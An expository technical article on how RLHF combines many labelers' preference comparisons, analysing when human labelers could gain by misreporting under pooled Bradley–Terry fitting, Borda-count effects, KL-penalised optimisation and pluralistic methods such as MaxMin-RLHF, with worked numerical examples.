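# Strategyproof aggregation of many people's feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

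## How one system learns from many people, and what counts as misreporting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. A labeler sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, a training procedure adjusts the system to give more answers like the ones people picked. Developers use RLHF to turn a language model that only continues text into a chat assistant, and they also use it in robotics and recommendation.

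Labelers disagree, but training usually produces one system for everybody, so some procedure has to combine their answers. A labeler who cares how the system behaves may get a system they prefer by giving answers that do not match their opinion. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by doing this. Voting theorists have studied strategyproofness for decades, but its study in RLHF is recent, and most of the results are theorems rather than experiments.

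### From comparisons to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the usual procedure. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers, and trained a language model to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to fit a reward model, which is a function that gives each output a score. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. OpenAI still lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data in its system card for GPT-5.6.

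Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a labeler prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic curve. Equal rewards give a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the observed choices as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths. Fitting then means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the one that maximises

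$$\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all comparisons. If a labeler met the same pair 100 times and picked the first output 73 times, the best fit would be a reward difference of $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1.

Pooled fitting sums over everyone's comparisons at once, with no record of who made which. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe pooling as the standard approach and object that it sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. Pooling does answer that question implicitly, because a single score estimated from many people's labels amounts to an aggregation rule, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The alternative is to fit one reward function per labeler and combine them explicitly.

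The last stage trains the policy, the system's rule for choosing outputs. Maximising the fitted reward alone would push the policy towards strange outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy $\pi$ maximises

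$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities lie from those of the reference policy. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

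where the sign $\propto$ means that one rescales the right-hand side until the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Each output keeps its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Rawat illustrates this with a choice between keeping and replacing a worn engine. The reference policy keeps it 40% of the time, the rewards are 0.2 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The multipliers are about 1.49 and 0.37, so the new policy keeps the engine 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would keep the engine 99.9% of the time. So when $\beta$ is small, a lie that reverses the order of two scores shifts nearly all the probability from one option to the other. Much of the theory on strategic labelers drops the penalty and lets the policy always choose the highest-scoring option.

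Rafailov and colleagues also showed that one can skip the separate reward model by solving the formula above for the reward and fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. This saves a good deal of computation but does not change the aggregation problem, since the same pooled choices determine the result.

### Two labelers, two features

Almost all the theorems assume a linear reward. Each output has a list of known features $\phi(y)$, each labeler has a list of weights $\theta$, and the reward is the weighted sum $\langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle$. This is a real simplification, because in practice reward models are large neural networks (Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters). Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that the features need not be simple properties of the text, and that a richer list of features can capture much of what looks nonlinear. This is mathematically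 correct, but adding features weakens the guarantees of some rules.

Suppose two labelers, Ines and Tom, judge answers to a medical question by how detailed and how cautious the answers are. Answer A scores 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on caution, and answer B scores 0.3 on detail and 0.9 on caution. Ines puts a weight of 2 on detail and 1 on caution, while Tom puts a weight of 0 on detail and 2 on caution.

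| | Reward from A | Reward from B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (2, 1) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 57% |
| Tom (0, 2) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 20% |
| Average reward | 1.10 | 1.65 | |

Ines slightly prefers A, so her choices are close to random. Tom strongly prefers B, so he chooses it almost every time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a person's preference shows up only in how consistently they choose the same answer. Comparisons of a single pair of answers reveal just one combination of a labeler's two weights, so the procedure needs varied pairs to recover both.

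The bottom row is what the literature calls social welfare. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whose definitions most of the later work can share, write $J_i(\pi)$ for the reward that labeler $i$ expects from a policy $\pi$ and define welfare as the average over the $k$ labelers,

$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi).$$

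Giving answer B is the best policy here. We can grade any other policy by its shortfall from the best welfare or by its approximation ratio, the share of the best welfare it achieves. Answer A falls short by 0.55 and has a ratio of two thirds. Averaging treats one unit of Ines's reward as worth as much as one of Tom's. It also assumes that the labelers fairly represent everyone the system will affect, which Kleine Buening and colleagues assume outright. Ouyang and colleagues were more cautious about their own contractors and wrote that the procedure aligns a model with a specific group of people rather than with human values at large.

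### What counts as a lie

In the set-up of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each labeler receives a fixed batch of comparisons and cannot choose what to compare. An honest labeler answers at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities for their true weights $\theta_i^*$. A dishonest one picks some other weights $\tilde\theta_i$ and answers every comparison as a person with those weights would. A rule $\hat\pi$ that turns data into a policy is strategyproof if, for every labeler $i$, every false $\tilde\theta_i$ and any data $D_{-i}$ from the others,

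$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big].$$

Here $D_i^*$ is the labeler's honest answers and $\tilde D_i$ is the false ones, and both sides of the inequality use the labeler's true reward. The labeler cares about the final policy, and about the reward estimate only because it affects that policy. Labelers receive no payment for honesty. Answering honestly must be a labeler's best choice whatever the others do, so a labeler doesn't need to guess their answers.

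Suppose a toy rule estimates each labeler's weights accurately and then gives the answer with the highest average reported reward. If both labelers are honest, it gives B, and Ines gets a reward of 1.5. If Ines instead answers as if her weights were 4 and −1, she picks A 94% of the time rather than 57%. Her reported rewards become 3.0 for A and 0.3 for B, and the averages become 1.70 and 1.05, so the rule gives A. Her true reward rises to 1.8, while welfare falls from 1.65 to 1.10. The toy rule is therefore not strategyproof, and pooled fitting can also reward lying.

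A weaker requirement allows small gains from misreporting. A rule is ε-strategyproof if the inequality holds after subtracting ε from the right-hand side, which means that no labeler can gain more than ε. Ines gained 0.3, so the toy rule fails for every ε below that. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions call the largest possible gain "regret". An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a computer search for profitable lies can miss the most profitable one, which may make a rule look more truthful than it is. The same problem applies here, so a small ε is most meaningful when it is proved.

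Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting by comparing whole patterns of answers. They decided against the perhaps more natural definition of a lie as a false label, where the labeler notes an honest reaction and then reports the opposite, because it would confuse manipulation with the correction of noise. Suppose Tom prefers B but picks A one time in five. If he went back and changed those slips to B, he would probably get a policy he likes better, and a definition based on labels would have to count this as successful manipulation. Comparing whole patterns avoids most of this problem.

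A labeler with weights ten times Tom's would pick B almost every time, so Tom's answers would look the same whether he exaggerated his weights tenfold or simply took more care. Defining misreporting as reporting false weights also leaves out some lies. Someone who answers honestly except on a few chosen comparisons may not match any set of weights, so a guarantee against false weights does not automatically cover them.

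### Honest noise, sabotage and self-interest

Labels can be wrong for reasons other than strategy. The contractors in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would agree at about that rate if each picked the better output 84% of the time, so the figure could reflect noise alone or a mix of noise and real disagreement. Some noise averages out. In the data for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

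Other errors are biased in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question looks. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a serious problem for anyone who averages labels, and a strategyproof rule doesn't solve it, because a person with no settled preference has nothing to misreport.

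Saboteurs are a different case. Researchers who study corrupted feedback typically assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the data and ask how much damage the training procedure can withstand. They do not consider the attacker's own preferences. Strategyproofness offers little protection against saboteurs, because it only ensures that lying will not get someone a system they like better, and a saboteur is willing to end up with a worse one.

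A strategic labeler wants a system that is good by their own standards and would lie only to get closer to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that people overstate their views to push a language model towards a favoured narrative, but do not document a case. The theorems do not establish how common such people are. A contractor on an hourly wage may not care what the finished model says about politics, but a campaign group invited to give feedback on that subject probably does. Because strategic labelers respond to incentives, a change of rule can make honesty their best option, but incentives do not correct noise or stop sabotage.

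### When several people lie together

A rule that no individual can exploit may still be exploited by a campaign group whose members coordinate their votes. Suppose three labelers settle three yes-or-no questions about a system's behaviour by majority vote. Each labeler wants "yes" on a different question, which is worth 3 points to them, and "no" on the other two, worth 1 point each. If they all vote honestly, the answer to every question is "no" and each labeler gets 2 points. Nobody can do better by changing only their own votes. But if all three vote "yes" on every question, each gets 3 points.

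A rule is group-strategyproof if no group of people can misreport together and all end up strictly better off. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2018) defines the property this way, and *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) gives essentially the same definition. Since a group may have one member, every group-strategyproof rule is also strategyproof. But some well-known strategyproof rules are not group-strategyproof. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes that taking the median of the reports separately in each dimension is one example.

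In the three-question example, the pact leaves everyone better off because majority voting ignored how much each question mattered. Pacts are a concern when they harm people outside them. However, ruling out every pact is very restrictive. Tang and colleagues studied rules that choose a single point in a space of two or more dimensions, where each person wants the point to be as close as possible to their own position. They proved that if a rule uses no randomness and chooses the point everyone reports when all reports agree, it can be group-strategyproof only if it always chooses the point reported by one fixed person.

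Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, set a milder requirement. They group people by their favourite output and cap the probability that a group can secure for that output by misreporting. The cap rises with the group's share of the population. In the strictest version, 30% of the people can never secure more than a 30% chance for their favourite. This limits how over-represented a group can become but, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't guarantee that its members do best by being honest.

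### Two questions for every rule

A rule that always gives answer A is easy to build, and nobody can manipulate it, alone or in a group, because its answer doesn't depend on what the labelers report. But it would give Ines and Tom only two thirds of the welfare that answer B offers. With other numbers the loss could be far larger. In the worst case, even a strategyproof rule that uses the labelers' reports can lose almost all of the welfare.

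For any rule meant to handle strategic labelers, we therefore need to know who can gain by lying and how much, and how much welfare the rule gives up when everyone is honest. The welfare loss matters because protecting against lying reduces welfare even in a population where nobody would have lied.

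## Pooled reward fitting: when a lie pays and when it does not

Under pooled fitting, a dishonest labeler can influence the result only by changing how often one output beats another in the pooled data. One theorem implies that labelers can gain by lying, while another implies that they do best by telling the truth. Both come from the same equation, but they assume that the system does different things with the fitted rewards.

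### The Borda count inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model ranks outputs by Borda count when the labels depend on information the model isn't given, such as who provided them. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points wins.

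Suppose there is a finite list of outputs and labelers compare every pair equally often. Write $p(a,c)$ for the share of comparisons between $a$ and $c$ that $a$ wins. Pooled fitting then looks for the rewards $r$ that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs } \{a,c\}} \Big[\, p(a,c)\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) + p(c,a)\log\sigma\big(r(c)-r(a)\big) \Big].$$

At the maximum, a tiny change in $r(a)$ makes no difference to this sum. Each pair that contains $a$ contributes $p(a,c)-\sigma(r(a)-r(c))$ to the derivative, so the contributions must cancel:

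$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) \;=\; \sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c) \qquad\text{for every output } a.$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for $a$ against all its opponents, and the right side adds up the win rates that the labelers produced. The fitted model may get every individual win rate wrong, as long as each output's total is right.

If $r(a)$ is larger than $r(b)$, the model predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against every third output and beats $b$ more than half the time. So $a$ has the higher predicted total and, by the equation, the higher observed total. Two outputs with equal rewards have equal totals for the same reason. The rewards therefore rank the outputs in the same order as the observed totals. If every labeler answers from a fixed ranking, an output's total is its Borda score divided by the number of labelers.

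The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function that can give any output any score. It also allows a slight penalty on large rewards. Without one, an output that never wins a comparison would need a reward of minus infinity. The penalty adds $\lambda r(a)$ to the left-hand side. This term also grows with $r(a)$, so the argument still works.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the result on artificial data in which a hidden coin toss determined whether some options were worth a lot or nothing. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average reward.

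Real training does not meet these conditions exactly, because developers rarely show all pairs equally often. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let some outputs appear more often than others. Pooled fitting then ranks outputs by a weighted Borda count, in which a win against a more frequent output counts for more. This still requires drawing the two outputs in each pair independently. If some pairs are over-represented in any other way, the ordering argument no longer holds.

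A real reward model also cannot give every output its own score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies models that score outputs through a learned list of features. Two outputs with the same features get the same reward, whatever the labelers say about them. Richer features remove this error but expose more disagreements that no single score can reproduce. In tests on recorded preferences, the total error was often lowest with a feature list of intermediate length. The paper also cites an earlier result that pooled fitting follows the majority if only one person labels each comparison. The Borda count is therefore an idealised description of pooled fitting, but it is still useful for finding lies that work.

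### Burying a rival

In an invented example, five labelers compare three outputs and answer without noise. Three labelers rank the outputs A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. The two who favour B then lie about a single pair, claiming to prefer C to A.

| | Honest | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 60% |
| A beats C | 100% | 60% |
| B beats C | 100% | 100% |
| Total for A | 1.6 | 1.2 |
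| Total for B | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total for C | 0 | 0.4 |

With honest answers, A has the highest total and therefore the highest reward, but after the lie B does. If we set A's reward to 0, since only differences between rewards matter, the fitted rewards after the lie are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. A system that always gives the highest-reward output then switches from A to B, as the liars wanted.

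Voting theorists call this burying. The lie leaves B's total at 1.4 but moves 0.4 from A to C. The fitted model now predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of the labelers chose A. No reward function can match all three observed win rates, so the fitted one approximates them and ranks A and B in the wrong order.

If only one of the two people lies, A and B tie at 1.4, and a system that breaks ties with a coin toss gives B half the time instead of never. The rule is therefore not strategyproof, since strategyproofness requires that no single person can gain by lying.

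The liars would be hard to catch because their answers fit a consistent ranking, B, C, A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same numbers but honest answers. Three people prefer blue to red to green, and two prefer red to green to blue. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most people like blue best. The paper presents this as a fault in how pooled fitting treats sincere opinions. A reward model gets the same data in both cases, so inspecting the pooled comparisons could not reveal whether anyone had lied.

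Whether the lie works also depends on how often the developer shows each output. Under the weighted Borda count of Gölz and colleagues, the lie makes B the winner only if C accounts for more than a fifth of the outputs drawn for comparison. When outputs are drawn uniformly, C accounts for a third. A labeler who wants to bury a rival needs a weak output to rank above it, and the lie works better the more often that weak output is drawn.

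Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that annotators may have a reason to misreport, as voting theorists had long known voters do in Borda elections. They didn't look for strategic labelers in practice. Kim and colleagues ran a simulation using 1,297 people's real rankings of 20 films. They let one group of people with the same favourite film misreport, and measured how much this helped the group. Under pooled fitting with no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the average gain was 0.061, or about six percentage points of extra probability for the favourite, compared with 0.012 under a method that trains the policy to win head-to-head comparisons. Because the misreporting was simulated, the result shows that the group could gain from it but not whether anyone would have tried.

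Individual cases differ widely from the six-point average. When the system always gives the top-scoring output, most lies leave that output unchanged, but a few replace it with a different one. In the five-labeler example, 40% of the labelers can lie to make the system always give their favourite output, which it would never give if they were honest. Kim and colleagues proved that pooled fitting violates every cap on a group's influence that their framework allows, even the loosest.

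### The same fit as a randomly drawn labeler

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a contrasting result. They consider a system that chooses between two outputs at a time, giving $y$ rather than $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $r$ is the fitted reward. The system therefore sometimes gives the output with the lower reward, just as the Bradley–Terry model assumes a person would.

The five labelers show why this matters. Suppose users request each of the three pairs equally often. The chance that the system ends up giving A is then A's predicted total divided by three, and the fitting equation makes that total equal to the observed one. Suppose the two liars value B at 1, A at 0.6 and C at 0. Their average payoff with honest answers is

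$$\tfrac13\,(0.6\times1.6 + 1\times1.4 + 0\times 0) \approx 0.79.$$

After the lie it is $\tfrac13(0.6\times1.2+1\times1.4+0\times0.4)\approx0.71$. The lie has moved 0.4 from A to C, and the liars prefer A to C, so they have only hurt themselves. The lie worked before because A's fall changed which output came first, but a system that answers in proportion doesn't depend on which output comes first.

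The general proof uses linear rewards. For a query $z$ that offers $y$ and $y'$, let $\alpha_z=\phi(y)-\phi(y')$ be the difference between their features, and let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels that favour $y$. When the reward model is linear, with fitted weights $\hat\theta$, the fitting equation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\langle\alpha_z,\hat\theta\rangle)\,\alpha_z\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mu_z\,\alpha_z\big].$$

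If we multiply both sides by labeler $n$'s true weights $\theta_n$, the left side becomes the labeler's average gain from the trained system, because $\langle\alpha_z,\theta_n\rangle$ is how much labeler $n$ gains from getting $y$ rather than $y'$. The right side becomes the same labeler's average gain if each query were instead answered with the choice of one labeler drawn at random from those who label such queries. So every labeler gains exactly as much on average from the trained system as from the random draw.

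Under a random draw, a labeler has no reason to lie. Their answer counts only when the draw picks them, and then the system does what they said, so choosing the output they prefer is best on every query, whatever the others do. If labels are noise-free, an honest labeler does this, so pooled fitting is strategyproof. When everyone contributes the same share of labels on every kind of query, the result is a random dictatorship, which others have proposed as an aggregation rule.

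This theorem requires labelers' true rewards to be linear in the same features that the reward model uses, because otherwise multiplying by $\theta_n$ does not give the labeler's payoff. A model that can score every output freely is a special case with one feature per output, so both theorems apply to the five labelers. A penalty on large weights shifts the result slightly.

The most demanding condition is that users ask the same mix of queries as the labelers saw. Suppose users only ask for a choice between A and B. The lie then raises B's share of the answers from 40% to 58% and the liars' payoff from 0.76 to 0.83. When users ask about all three pairs, losses on the other two outweigh this gain. So if labelers know that some comparisons appear in training but hardly ever in use, they can lie about those comparisons with almost no loss to themselves.

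### Labelers who feel doubt

Honest labels are noisy under the Bradley–Terry model, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this noise restores a reason to misreport. An honest labeler who slightly prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other, and would do better by always picking the preferred one. Labelers gain by reporting their true weights multiplied by any number above 1, and a larger number always gains them more, so no misreport is optimal.

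In the medical example, Ines picks her favourite, answer A, 57% of the time, and Tom picks it 20% of the time. If this is the only choice the system faces, pooled fitting makes it give A about 39% of the time, the average of the two rates. If Ines instead always picks A, the system gives A 60% of the time, and her reward rises from 1.62 to 1.68.

This lie is milder than burying, since Ines never claims to prefer something she dislikes. But it still does harm, because noisy answers carry information about how much people care, and exaggeration removes it. If Tom responds by always picking B, the system gives each answer half the time. Ines's weak preference then counts as much as Tom's strong one, so average welfare is 1.38, compared with 1.44 when both are honest.

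The smaller a labeler's share of the data, the less she gains from exaggerating. Ines supplies half the labels, but if she were one of a thousand labelers with equal shares, she would gain about 0.0001.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound how far noise can move pooled fitting away from the noise-free rule. They summarise a system by its impact, which is the average amount by which its answers shift each feature compared with a coin toss. The distance between the impact under noisy labels and the impact under noise-free labels is at most

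$$A\sum_{n}\lambda_n\, e^{-\eta m_n}.$$

Here $\lambda_n$ is labeler $n$'s share of the labels, $A$ is the average size of the feature difference between two outputs, and $\eta$ is the precision of the labels, which multiplies all rewards. $m_n$ is the smallest reward gap labeler $n$ sees in any query. If $\eta m_n = 5$ for every labeler, the sum is below 0.01 and honesty is very nearly optimal. But a single query whose two outputs have nearly equal rewards for labeler $n$ makes $m_n$ small and the bound weak. For Ines and Tom, the bound is 0.42, while the actual distance is 0.10.

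Close calls may well be common in practice, given how often the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues disagreed. The Bradley–Terry model also cannot represent the one-sided errors that Ghafouri and colleagues found. The equivalence with a random draw still holds, because it applies to any labels, but the labeler drawn may pick an answer that does not reflect their preferences.

### How hard the policy optimises

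The two theorems therefore describe two ways of using one fitted reward. The Borda result predicts successful lies when the system always gives the top-scoring output, while the random-labeler result predicts honesty when the system answers in proportion to the fitted odds. Actual training falls between these two cases, at a point set by $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

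The trained policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives all outputs equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the odds between any two outputs equal the fitted odds. A smaller $\beta$ raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the Borda winner approaches 1. Gölz and colleagues show that a fixed limit on the distance from the reference policy leads to the same set of policies as a penalty on that distance.

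The table applies this to the five labelers, with a uniform reference policy and the same values as before for the two liars (1 for B, 0.6 for A and 0 for C). Its numbers are calculated from the formulas, and no one has run this as an experiment.

| $\beta$ | Honest: chance of A / B / C | Liars' payoff if honest | After the lie: chance of A / B / C | Liars' payoff after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
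| 1 | 60% / 40% / 0% | 0.76 | 38% / 51% / 11% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 69% / 31% / 0% | 0.72 | 34% / 63% / 3% | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 84% / 16% / 0% | 0.67 | 23% / 77% / 0% | 0.91 |
| near 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.60 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 1.00 |

At $\beta=1$ the lie makes B more likely, but it also makes the system output C 11% of the time, and the liars end up slightly worse off. At $\beta=0.25$ strong optimisation removes C almost entirely, so the liars gain from B and lose almost nothing from C. They neither gain nor lose at a $\beta$ of about 0.89. As the policy optimises harder, liars gain more from a small change in the order of the rewards and lose less from having praised a bad output.

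A $\beta$ of 1 doesn't guarantee honesty, though, because the theorem covers a system that chooses between two outputs at a time, and here it chooses among three. If the liars valued A below about 0.51, they would gain from lying even at $\beta=1$, because they would lose little when C displaces A.

The result also depends on the reference policy. If the untrained model would almost never produce C, liars lose nothing by praising C at any $\beta$. At $\beta=1$ their payoff would go from 0.76 to 0.83, the same as when users only request the choice between A and B. If a developer includes absurd outputs that the system would never give, labelers can safely rank them above a rival output to lower the rival's reward.

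Softer optimisation can lower welfare when labelers are honest. Suppose the three other labelers value A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0. If everyone is honest, always giving A achieves an average welfare of 0.84, while the policy at $\beta=1$ achieves 0.81, a loss of 0.03. If the two would lie under full optimisation, welfare there falls to 0.76, so setting $\beta$ to 1 improves welfare by 0.05. Developers usually choose $\beta$ for other reasons, so any effect on labelers' honesty is a by-product.

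### What pooled fitting gives up when everyone is honest

Even when everyone answers honestly, the Borda winner can be bad for welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. A minority need the grant to afford college. Pooled fitting counts how many people prefer each answer, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

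If labels are noise-free, no fitting method can always tell from comparisons which output has the higher average reward. Suppose output $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, $b$ is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so it is better than $a$ on average. In another, $b$ is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it is worse on average. Labelers split evenly in both populations, so the comparisons are identical. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled fitting ranks outputs by average reward when people's departures from that average are drawn independently from the same distribution for every output and are reasonably well behaved.

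The paper's remedy is a reward model that learns a range of scores for each output instead of one number. When trained on a dataset in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, such models showed much more unexplained disagreement than when trained on either half alone. An ordinary pooled model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts written to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13% in the better version, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68% to 66%. The experiment involved no strategic labelers, and a system that avoids whatever some labelers strongly dislike may give people a new reason to exaggerate their dislikes.

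Noisy labels contain some information about intensity, and Gölz and colleagues worked out how much it helps. They let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and multiply them by a sharpness $s$ before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. With no penalty for leaving the reference policy and unlimited data, pooled fitting always achieves at least the following share of the best possible welfare:

$$\left(\frac{2}{s}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-s}}{1+e^{-s}}\right)^{2}.$$

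At a sharpness of 5, where a labeler picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, this guarantee is about 16%. If each labeler makes only one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee more than the unsquared expression, which is about 39%. Both figures are for the worst possible population, and results for a typical population may be far better. The guarantee gets worse as choices get sharper, because decisive answers contain less information about how much people care.

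A penalty for leaving the reference policy can make the worst case much worse, with pooled fitting's share of the best welfare shrinking exponentially as $s$ grows. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three outputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in which most comparisons involve $c$. Nearly everyone loves $c$ and mildly likes $a$, while a tiny minority likes only $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ usually lose to $c$, but the minority's votes give $b$ a slightly better record, so it gets a higher reward than $a$. If the reference policy almost never produces $c$ and the penalty keeps the trained policy from producing it much more often, the trained policy mostly produces $b$, which hardly anybody wants. The same mismatch between the outputs compared and the outputs the policy produces let labelers bury an output at no loss to themselves, but here it lowers welfare even though every labeler is honest.

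## One labeler against methods built for divided groups

Two methods from 2024 avoid pooling by fitting a separate reward for each labeler or group and then combining the rewards by an explicit rule. Both assume that people answer honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that one dishonest labeler can steer either method.

### Separate rewards, one policy

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example of how pooling feedback loses information. Half the population values outputs A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Every comparison in the pooled data splits evenly, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise. If the developer fits a separate reward model to each half, they can see that B is the only output both halves value at 1/2.

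Their method starts from comparisons sorted by party, where a party is a person or a group with lasting preferences. It estimates the weights $\theta_m$ of all $M$ parties together and assumes that these weights are mixtures of a few shared patterns, so parties with little data benefit from the data of others. Around each estimate it builds a confidence set $C_m$, which holds the weights that remain plausible given the party's comparisons. No weight vector in the set may be longer than a fixed cap $B$. The method then chooses the policy

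$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta_1\in C_1,\dots,\theta_M\in C_M} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\langle\theta_m,\phi(\pi)\rangle,$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature list of the policy's outputs. Taking the minimum makes the estimate cautious, because a policy scores poorly if its value depends on features that the comparisons hardly tested. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this version Pessimistic Social Welfare. Zhong and colleagues proved that its welfare shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, as long as the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. They also analysed versions that maximise the product of the parties' rewards or the reward of the worst-off party. Their experiments used artificial data.

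*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers which labelers belong to which group instead of requiring that information in advance. Its algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each labeler to the model that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model on its assigned labelers' data, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To train the policy, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, updates the policy to raise that group's reward, and repeats.

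In one test, GPT-4 simulated 60 labelers from two groups, and after four rounds the algorithm had assigned all of them to the correct group. A single reward model fitted to the pooled data correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were equally large, but 42% when the first group outnumbered it ten to one. On one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat its starting version in 58% of comparisons by one group's standards and 56% by the other's. With pooled fitting on the ten-to-one data, the win rates were 56% and 45%, respectively.

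Later work has mostly dealt with the amount of computation required. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation. *MPO* instead combines policies already trained for different preferences. Zhong and colleagues list further successors, including one that replaces fixed groups with a description of each user's context. They state in the current version of their paper that their guarantees assume non-strategic feedback.

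### Pretending to dislike a feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested both methods on small examples with unlimited data and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. Under these conditions, the confidence sets shrink to single points, and Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the output with the highest average reported reward. This is the toy rule that Ines exploited.

Output $a$ has the features (1/2, 1/2) and output $b$ has (3/4, 0). The first labeler's true weights are (1, 0), so this person prefers $b$ and is indifferent to the second feature. This labeler lies by reporting (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature. The second labeler is honest and has different weights in each example.

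| | Reward from $a$ | Reward from $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler, truth (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First labeler, report (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler, welfare example (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second labeler, MaxMin example (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, the totals under honest feedback are 1 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$, so the method selects $a$. The lie lowers the total for $a$ to 0.5, so the method selects $b$ instead. The liar gains 1/4 and the second labeler loses 1/2.

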